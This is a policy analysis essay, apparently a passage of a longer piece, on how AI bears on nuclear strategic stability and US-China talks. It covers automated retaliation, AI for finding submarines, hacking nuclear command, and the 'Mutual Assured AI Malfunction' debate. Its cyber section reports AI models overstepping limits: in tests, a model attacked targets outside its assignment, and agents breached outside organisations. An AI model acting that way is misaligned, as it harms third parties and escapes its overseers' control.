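The reply is weakest when a government fears a disarming strike, one that would destroy its nuclear forces or kill its leaders before they could respond. Country B in the earlier example expected half its missiles to survive, so it could wait until a person was sure of the warning. If B instead expects to lose its leader and nearly all its missiles in the first few minutes, waiting for a person may mean never retaliating. An automatic system would then give B a better chance of retaliating, and B may accept the risk of an accident in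 return.

Blair writes that Soviet leaders rejected the American practice of giving commanders launch authority in advance because it clashed with their centralised political system. Instead, "in desperation", Blair writes, they dug deep command bunkers and automated retaliation, though accounts differ on whether the automated system, Perimeter, could act without its crew. Automation may therefore appeal most to a leadership that fears a first strike and also distrusts its own officers.

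China's position today is less extreme, but its researchers have similar worries. Some warn that American AI could make it easier to find and destroy Chinese missiles in a crisis, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, which summarises a New York Times report from November 2026. China has about 620 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have about 1,800 deployed on missiles and bombers. China has also built about 320 silos and tested a long-range missile from a submarine. The United States objects to this build-up, but the build-up may make the human-control pledge easier for China to keep, because a country confident that some of its missiles will survive has less need to react instantly.

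A government might also break the pledge because it believes its rival already has. Without a way to check, a false intelligence report could be enough to convince it. Whether it would then gain by automating depends again on how much of its nuclear force would survive an attack. If its submarines are safe at sea, it doesn't need to decide faster, even if its rival has faster software.

The reply is also less convincing for the broader promises that cover warnings and strike options, because faster and more accurate software would tempt a government to drop the human check even in peacetime. Governments have the most reason to break this part of the promise, and a rival would find it the hardest part to check.

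A state that wants its rivals to keep people in control could instead try to reduce their fear of a first strike by limiting its weapons and missile defences that threaten their ability to retaliate. Many of these are still large enough for rivals to count.

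## Whether frontier AI belongs on strategic stability agendas

Officials who want AI on the agenda of stability talks could mean any of four things: AI inside their own nuclear command systems (NC3), AI that finds or targets a rival's nuclear forces, cyber operations that use AI against a rival's NC3, or frontier models themselves, whatever their use. A fair test for each is whether it changes a government's incentive to strike first. This test leaves out many serious dangers. For example, a terrorist could use a model to design a virus that kills millions of people without giving any government a reason to strike first.

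AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) belongs on strategic stability agendas, mostly because a false warning could prompt a launch. Mistaken longer-range predictions can do similar harm. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automated nuclear systems, describes VRYAN, a computer program the Soviet Union created to assess the risk of an American first strike. A program that overestimates this risk gives the country using it a reason to attack when the other side isn't preparing to.

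Automated retaliation could in principle discourage a first strike. Lowther and McGiffin, who advocate an American "dead hand", fear that hypersonic missiles and other new weapons leave people too little time to respond. But *Out of the Loop Again* acknowledges that very few scholars want to automate nuclear use.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Russia and China hide some of their missiles on trucks, and all five NPT nuclear-weapon states hide some on submarines. AI could help with each of the three ways that Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the 80,000 Hours podcast a state could take away a rival's ability to retaliate: destroying every weapon at once, disabling the networks that carry the launch order, or building defences that stop the surviving missiles.

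Submarines are the hardest targets to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for low-frequency sound, but modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who appeared with Lalwani, said AI might help by combining data from sonar, magnetic sensors that react to a steel hull, and satellite radar that might pick up a faint wake on the surface. A person might dismiss each signal as noise, but a program that compared thousands of sensors could detect when several signals coincide.

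Most specialists who have studied the question doubt that AI and better sensors would be enough to threaten missile submarines. *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. It found that only AI that processes passive sonar, which listens without sending out a pulse, improved detection, and that the gains were "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025) adds that American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, so searching for them would be enormously expensive and might well fail.

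*Transparent Oceans?*, an Australian National University paper by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, is more pessimistic. According to its subtitle, the task of countering detection "may be insuperable". The reassuring findings also apply best to the quietest fleets. Sanchez concludes that new technology does not threaten submarine forces that are "currently survivable", which leaves open how many are. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. AI could therefore worry Russia or China more than the United States.

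AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers, because satellites already collect more images than analysts can study. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives programmers photographs to train software on. The software could help an attacker without finding a launcher's exact location. Public studies usually assume that the attacker would bombard the whole area where a launcher might be, so shrinking that area by nine tenths would cut the number of warheads needed by roughly as much. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) discusses an estimate that satellites passing over the roads every 24 minutes, together with drones and other aerial surveillance, could track launchers in real time.

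States have cheap ways to hide mobile missiles. MacDonald's *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* finds that simple changes in how crews operate can easily keep the missiles survivable today, and that technical countermeasures could do so into the near future. Lalwani's examples include netting over roads, decoy trucks, and short drives at night or under cloud, none of which requires AI as good as the attacker's.

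The attacker also has to destroy almost everything. Suppose country B has six submarines at sea and 50 mobile launchers, and country A has the same chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, the results are:

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 56 | Average number that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Practically zero | 28 |
| 90% | 0.3% | 5.6 |
| 95% | 6% | 2.8 |
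| 99% | 57% | 0.6 |

Even at 95%, A would probably miss something, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. In reality the chances would not be independent, because a decoy that fooled the software once would probably fool it again. If A failed, it might therefore miss many launchers. A also could not rehearse the attack, so its president would have to trust an untested claim that the software had found everything.

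Specialists disagree about how much partial success matters. In the classic theory of mutual assured destruction, a few surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack. But American policy has long aimed at limiting damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. By that reasoning, cutting B's surviving weapons from 28 to three matters a lot, even if A still cannot expect to destroy them all.

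The same change also frightens B. As B expects fewer of its launchers to survive an attack, it has more reason to launch on warning, drive its launchers faster or let junior commanders fire without further orders. AI could therefore make the weaker country more likely to shoot first, long before the stronger one could realistically disarm it. B can also build more missiles. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) reported that the United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing spending on finding mobile missiles, and warned of arms races and more dangerous crises. For these reasons, AI that finds nuclear forces has the strongest claim to be on the agenda.

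### Could cheaper weapons end deterrence?

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that the cost of countering retaliatory forces has protected them more than physical limits have. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the country building missiles has the cost advantage. If AI did most of the engineering and the interceptor cost $100,000, the advantage would shift to the country building interceptors. Pimpale expects that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s.

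A country that was well ahead in AI could then afford several huge projects at once. It could cover the oceans with radar satellites and with laser satellites that can detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would follow any submarines the satellites found, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would be ready to shoot down any missiles that were still launched.

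The tenfold saving is the weakest part of the argument. Pimpale's evidence includes the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and development make up 28% to 48% of spending, and administration and sales another 21% or 22%. If AI did all of this work for free, total costs would fall by between half and about two thirds. A tenfold saving requires a 90% cut, so AI would also have to remove most of the cost of building and launching the rockets, including physical labour and materials. Pimpale replies that engineering and testing also account for much of the price of components. A camera that satellites use to work out their orientation, for example, can cost more than $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand.

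Winter-Levy is more sceptical about missile defence. Software could help to distinguish warheads from decoys, but it would need good data on decoys, which rivals have strong reason to hide. Rivals could also corrupt the data by staging misleading missile tests. Decoys are usually much cheaper than interceptors, and even if missile defence were perfect, a country could still deliver a bomb by underwater drone.

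A rival could at least see these projects, and could respond to new satellites by building more launchers or decoys. But if an intelligence agency got much better at reading the images it already had, outsiders might not notice. Winter-Levy thinks one country could then be more vulnerable than it realises for a period. Talks would do little to reveal such a breakthrough, because the country that made it would have a strong reason to keep it secret.

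### Hacking nuclear command

A cyberattack on NC3 could blind warning systems or delay a launch order while the attacker hunted for missile-carrying submarines and trucks, but it would be unlikely to disarm a country by itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) describes an American system of individual ground, space and airborne parts spread across the armed services, so no single break-in would disable them all. An attacker would also need to stay inside the networks undetected until the day of the strike. Testing the software on the real target would risk discovery, so the attacker would have to practise on a model built from incomplete intelligence.

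Pimpale, who is otherwise pessimistic, also thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack a launch-on-warning system outright. But AI that finds software flaws might help an attacker confuse or delay the system, or make its operators trust it less. If the defender discovered the intrusion, it might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming and launch first. AI-enabled attacks on NC3 therefore belong on the agenda even if they rarely succeed.

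Evidence about AI's hacking ability changed quickly in 2026. In February, OpenAI treated a model as a "High" cyber risk for the first time, as a precaution. In May, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the newest models were ahead of the trend since 2024 on its cyber tasks. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at "Critical", the level above "High".

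Later that month the institute reported on a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In a full simulation, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. The public cannot use Astra in this form, but a government that had built or stolen such a model could also remove the safeguards, so the test is relevant to what states might do.

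None of these results comes from a nuclear network. OpenAI's classification is a company's judgement about hacking in general, and the institute ran its test in a simulation. The results do not establish whether a model could get into an isolated military system, stay hidden there for months or disable enough of it to stop retaliation. Defenders will use AI too, and it is unclear which side will gain more. But the results are a good reason for governments to look for weaknesses in their own nuclear systems.

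AI agents also make it harder to tell who is behind an attack. Even OpenAI did not know at first that its own agents were probably behind the Hugging Face attack. That same month, July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. Neither case involved a nuclear system, but officers who found an agent in an early-warning network might have only minutes to decide whether a rival government had sent it.

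### "Superintelligence Strategy" and its critics

The case for discussing frontier models is that governments might attack each other to stop one from being built. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make this case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They use "superintelligence" in the researchers' sense rather than Trump's. They fear that a state with sole control of it could invent ways to detect submarines underwater and track every mobile launcher, and so escape nuclear retaliation.

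Hendrycks and colleagues expect a rival that believed this to sabotage the project before it could succeed, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A government could start with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the standoff safer by agreeing which steps would provoke which response, building data centres away from cities and developing ways to inspect each other's work. If the researchers are right, frontier models clearly meet the test, because they would give one nuclear power a reason to attack another's data centres, which might start a wider war.

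The theory depends on several separate claims about how governments would behave. Delaney reviews each in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*. Critics have disputed most of these claims.

One objection is that governments cannot observe each other's AI progress well enough to know when to act. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, imagines Washington seeing China stockpile advanced chips and then sabotaging a project that turns out to be a national cloud-computing service. Washington could also miss a real breakthrough, because better algorithms leave little for satellites to photograph. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a powerful model built relatively cheaply. Fear of such surprises could lead each side to attack early in case the other was about to attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that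 sabotage would do little to stop advances that come from better algorithms.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, which favours stopping frontier AI development, asks whether there is a level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time. Hendrycks and his colleagues propose acting when AI begins to do AI research entirely by itself. Nobody has observed that process, so estimates of how quickly superintelligence would follow are guesses. David Abecassis of MIRI thinks it could take days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that most projections allow months or years.

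Another objection is that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, point out that a government loses its project whether it gives up or is sabotaged. Suppose a government would gain 100 from success and lose 5 from failure, and rivals stop such projects nine times out of ten. The expected gain from trying is 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 5, or 5.5, compared with zero for giving up. The government would keep going unless it stood to lose more than about 11 from failure. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would also have to spend heavily on protection, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. That may slow a project down, but it is a weaker result than deterrence.

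Peter Wildeford, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Oscar Delaney doubt that the United States or China could get far enough ahead to dominate the other, since the two are probably only months apart. They also question whether a victim could tell who had sabotaged it. Hendrycks and Khoja say the victim doesn't need to know, because their theory relies on stopping projects rather than on retaliation. But they also want early sabotage to work as a warning that the project has gone too far, and an unexplained breakdown at a data centre is a poor warning if its owner thinks it was an accident.

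Hendrycks and Khoja's best reply is that the race itself is dangerous and governments will consider sabotage with or without a theory about it. That is plausible, but it leaves open whether AI projects should be easy or hard to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want them to stay vulnerable, so that nobody can race to superintelligence safely. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make the AI industry more resilient, drawing on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers resilience, along with restraint on both sides.

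Resilience also has a drawback. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if AI projects became nearly immune to hacking and other sabotage, a rival that still wanted to stop one would have to threaten it with missiles. The choice depends on whether the greater danger is that a country will gain a decisive lead or that its rivals will wrongly think it is about to. The evidence on submarines and mobile launchers suggests that mistaken fear is the greater danger for now.

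### Why frontier models make a poor agenda item

The claim that frontier models will upset the nuclear balance depends on several uncertain steps. Someone has to build a far more capable system, the system has to solve problems that may be limited by physics, and a military has to turn the answers into working weapons before its rivals adapt. The last step is usually slow. Perry World House argues this about military technology in general, and Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that it would probably be true even after a sudden breakthrough. He does not rule out progress too fast for a rival to respond in time, and he and his fellow guest want governments to prepare for it. But governments can prepare at home without negotiating over it.

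Perry World House argues that AI's military consequences "run through organizations rather than through the capabilities of any individual model". Nuclear negotiators would therefore do better to discuss uses of AI than individual models. The same model might write emails, read satellite images of missile bases or search for flaws in a warning network, and a limit on the model would affect all three uses.

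Most dangers of frontier AI also have no nuclear element. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves give equal prominence to the risk that AI will help rogue groups launch cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Missile negotiators have no special knowledge of either, and other officials could discuss these risks without waiting for progress on nuclear weapons.

A military framing could also speed up the race. If an American official told a Chinese counterpart that the next generation of models might end nuclear deterrence, Beijing would have a reason to build more AI and more warheads. Lalwani advises governments to be careful with statements about the need to be first to a "wonder weapon". Frelinger and Mueller see the expectation of an overwhelming first-mover advantage as a cause of the race. Avoiding the subject would not remove the fear, though, and Pimpale thinks governments that merely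 believe AI may weaken their deterrent will have reason to expand their arsenals and rely more on launching on warning.

Limits would be hard to negotiate in any case. Pimpale suggests capping satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research, but admits that the leading country would have little reason to sign. Caps on satellites and interceptors could at least be part of an ordinary bargain over missile defence.

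Sabotage of AI projects is one frontier AI issue that does fit stability talks. American and Chinese officials could tell each other whether they would treat an attack on a data centre as an act of war, and what kind of AI project they would feel compelled to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja want such a conversation so that threats of sabotage are clear. Critics who expect sabotage to start a war by mistake have at least as much reason to want it. Neither government would have to agree to limit its AI first.

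## Arguments over carrying AI through nuclear diplomacy

American officials who feared that an AI agent might break into a Chinese warning network could raise the risk in arms-control talks, talks between the two militaries, or trade talks. In 2026 Washington and Beijing mostly used the trade talks. The published arguments about this choice come largely from Americans, several of them former officials who have dealt with China. These arguments often conflate whether nuclear weapons are a good first topic for AI talks with whether nuclear diplomats should run those talks, though someone could easily support the first idea and oppose the second.

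### The case for a nuclear start

Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, favour beginning US-China talks on AI with nuclear weapons. Remler led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and attended the 2024 Geneva talks. In *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (CNAS, 2026), they call military AI "the most tractable issue" because both governments want to avoid an unintended war. The two countries compete or distrust each other on most other AI subjects. For example, Beijing's use of AI to track dissidents would complicate a discussion of misuse.

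Stokes and Remler propose that Trump and Xi reaffirm the Lima pledge, then let experts from both governments work out what it requires in practice. The talks could also cover conventional weapons, including what should happen if one country's autonomous drone ship collides with the other's. Some critics fear that an agreement would constrain the United States more than China. Stokes and Remler reply that Washington already has a policy on military AI, so its diplomats can promote that policy without giving up capabilities.

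*How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, by former US diplomat Jay Kimmel, offers some evidence that nuclear risk is a practical subject for AI talks between the US and China. Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had taken part in official talks with China to rate 12 possible topics for an AI safety dialogue. Only nuclear risk and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software scored above 50% for feasibility. Six people involved in unofficial talks or AI safety work were more optimistic about nearly every topic.

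The poll was very small, and Kimmel drew the former officials from his own contacts. They may also have rated nuclear risk highly because the Biden administration had already reached an understanding on it. Nuclear risk was still among the leading topics when Kimmel combined feasibility with value, but he recommends focusing first on how AI could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. His poll gives more support for discussing nuclear risk in AI talks than for having nuclear negotiators take on AI.

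Advocates of addressing AI through nuclear diplomacy can also point to existing officials, channels and habits, but these are much stronger between Washington and Moscow than between Washington and Beijing. During the spy balloon incident of February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line the two militaries had set up, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

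Nuclear officials don't necessarily understand AI either. Vaddi admitted on ChinaTalk that he couldn't keep up with McGuire in a conversation about what AI can do in the nuclear field, and he thought the same was true of many other nuclear specialists. McGuire recalled that the human-control promise slipped into the 2022 posture review almost because the Pentagon had "bigger fish to fry". Nuclear officials' experience with accidents and false alarms is valuable, but they would need to work with AI specialists.

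### What else comes with the nuclear agenda

The main worry is that a dispute over Taiwan or Ukraine would stop AI talks along with nuclear ones. This is reasonable, since China suspended arms control talks over Taiwan in 2024 and Russia refused talks over Ukraine. But holding AI talks in a different forum may not protect them. Kimmel notes that after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended talks on climate change and law enforcement as well as military ones. The 2024 suspension, however, did not formally include the AI dialogue.

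Including AI in nuclear diplomacy would probably also bring in disputes over relative strength, which could turn talks about preventing accidents into arguments about who is ahead. Kimmel thinks China is racing towards nuclear parity because it does not want to negotiate from a weaker position, and sees the same pattern in AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes the possibility that Beijing will instead emphasise that it is behind to win concessions, as some Americans believe it did when it joined the World Trade Organization.

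China's demand for a no-first-use promise could have a similar effect, as it did for a time in the detargeting talks. The risk of a Russian veto depends more on the forum. Russia could block a text on AI in the P5 process or at an NPT conference, but it has no vote in a nuclear dialogue between the United States and China.

Nuclear diplomats also have little experience negotiating over private companies' decisions. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published in War on the Rocks, Rebecca Gibbons contrasts the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who decide when to release models that others might use to cause great harm.

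This objection is weaker for a human-control pledge, since governments run their own nuclear command systems. Governments can also overrule companies. Brookings reports that on 12 June 2026 Washington ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use. The government later lifted the controls on Fable. The absence of companies is a bigger problem for an incident channel, as the delay in tracing the Hugging Face attack showed.

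### Using AI to revive nuclear diplomacy

In November 2026 Perry World House asked what AI diplomacy could do for nuclear risk reduction, reversing the usual question. Its argument starts from the failure of the old methods. Cold War treaties mainly involved two superpowers, but a new one might have to satisfy the United States, Russia and China. Wars and territorial disputes make agreement harder, and domestic politics could block a treaty even after negotiators finish it.

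Perry World House wants nuclear risk reduction to "piggyback" on governments' interest in managing AI. It thinks the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons might offer more room for agreement than other parts of either field. But it concedes that states like to keep their options open while they are still adopting a technology, which could make any agreement short-lived.

The Lima statement is some evidence that agreement is possible where there is overlap, but it is less clear that measures affecting China's arsenal would follow. If American officials used the AI dialogue to raise launch notices again, Beijing might see the dialogue as an indirect way to pursue arms control and become warier of it.

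### Confidence-building instead of arms control

Political scientist Erica Lonergan argued in War on the Rocks before the November exchange that Washington and Beijing should aim for confidence-building measures. She sees little appetite among the great powers for new arms control. Software is hard to check, and governments don't yet know which military advantages AI will bring, so they are reluctant to give any up.

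Confidence-building measures avoid much of this because they don't limit or eliminate weapons. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the United States used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1972 the two countries agreed on ways to avoid dangerous incidents at sea.

Lonergan admits that states can easily abandon such measures. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness. Negotiating the measures can also become an end in itself. But she sees some value even in a broken habit, because a change in a rival's usual behaviour may be an early warning of trouble. That works only once a habit exists, so silence on an AI channel that has never carried a message would give no such warning.

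Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that confidence-building on AI requires efforts to get beyond the security dilemma, in which one country's attempts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. If that means resolving the rivalry first, the Cold War is a counterexample, since Washington and Moscow opened their hotline during an arms race.

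Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, want even less bargaining than Lonergan. They propose that technical experts from the two countries regularly compare how they test models and reduce particular risks, with neither country making its precautions depend on the other's. They think the Lima statement worked this way, since each country already wanted humans to control nuclear use and the two negotiated only when and how to say so. They are probably right about the policy, but this doesn't explain why Beijing took so long to agree to the statement.

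The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research organisation in Washington, also recommends starting with tests for extreme risks. It compares them to crash tests for cars, but notes that an AI model can change after its release. McGuire, by contrast, wants the talks to lead to agreements that put some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI.

R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks but warns that they could drift into binding limits. R Street is a Washington research group that favours free markets. After Japan left the interwar naval treaties, the other navies found they had spent years planning around limits Japan no longer accepted. The Soviet Union secretly built a huge biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention banning such weapons. These are fair warnings about limits on AI development, but they count for less against a narrow human-control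 pledge, which usually requires countries to give up little.

### Who handles AI in Washington and Beijing

According to The Straits Times, the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department handles AI alongside nuclear weapons and missiles, and Washington has no equivalent. In the US, the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share the work, and the Treasury has led the 2026 talks with China.

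The contrast is smaller in practice. China's arms control department may write much of the policy, but a diplomat responsible for North America publicly represented China in the AI talks in 2024, and a trade official did so in 2026.

The choice of lead agency probably affects the agenda. The Straits Times reported that Bessent discussed AI alongside tariff cuts and farm purchases in his 10 November speech. In May he had described the aim as keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. China's announcement gave no details of the dialogue's scope, according to AI Safety in China's newsletter article *China, US launch AI dialogue*. An arms-control official would be more likely to ask what software does inside an early-warning system, but might also ask how many warheads China plans to build, which could end the meeting.

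Carrying AI through trade talks has its own linkage problem, since disputes over computer chips could hold back AI talks much as SDI held back missile cuts. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the Americans kept chip export controls out of their September talks with He. Keeping them out will be hard. Experts quoted in Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue* disagree on whether a dialogue requires tighter or looser controls. McGuire, who favours tighter controls, thinks Beijing sees the American wish for talks as a chance to extract concessions.

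Critics question the expertise of officials on both sides. R Street thinks the Treasury has "no business establishing technical norms around AI safety". MacCarthy and Schonander blame the poor results in Geneva on a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials. Their explanation may be too simple, because the Chinese team also included people from technology and industry agencies.

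Washington has not pursued AI dialogue with Beijing consistently. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue but that it didn't seem very interested. His successors changed their minds in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two countries went more than two years without an official AI dialogue.

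A permanent department in Beijing can keep working on a subject through changes of American president. But if the arms control department also ran the AI dialogue, a suspension like the one in 2024 might halt both arms control and AI talks. Running the AI dialogue through trade talks depends on the tariff truce and Bessent's standing with Trump, neither of which is certain to last.

### Objections that apply in any forum

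The Trump administration objected to the UN's broader resolution on military AI because it could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". That objection would apply to global AI rules of any kind. Klare connects it to Trump's aim of winning a race for global dominance in AI. It doesn't rule out a bilateral deal, and the administration later sought one with China.

Beijing suspects that American concern about AI safety is a pretext for holding China back. Four participants in the Geneva talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Sullivan said that Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit any capability as "a trap". An article on China-US Focus, a website about relations between the two countries, argues that American technology restrictions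 have made China much less willing to cooperate on AI.

The narrow human-control pledge avoids both objections because it needs no global regulator and a country can keep it without slowing its AI industry or buying fewer chips. This is a better argument for handling AI through nuclear diplomacy than the experience of nuclear diplomats, but it applies only to the pledge. An agreement on how to test frontier models would raise both objections again, whoever negotiated it.

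### What each position predicts

Few of these authors say what would prove them wrong, but their arguments imply different predictions about what would follow an agreement or a crisis.

| Position | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Start with nuclear weapons (Stokes and Remler) | A pledge on nuclear use leads to expert talks, then to talks on other military AI | Leaders repeat the pledge, but no expert talks follow |
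| Keep AI away from nuclear diplomacy (its critics) | AI talks stall when they are part of nuclear talks and survive when they are separate | Separate AI talks also stop in a crisis, or nuclear channels keep working |
| Use AI to revive nuclear risk reduction (Perry World House) | Agreement on AI leads to nuclear measures such as launch notices | AI talks advance while nuclear talks stay frozen |
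| Build confidence without limits (Lonergan) | Rivals agree on voluntary channels when they can't agree on limits, and use them in a crisis | The channels exist, but nobody answers |
| Exchange technical methods only (MacCarthy and Schonander) | Experts keep meeting if weapons limits and chip controls stay off the agenda | A dispute over chips or Taiwan ends the meetings anyway |
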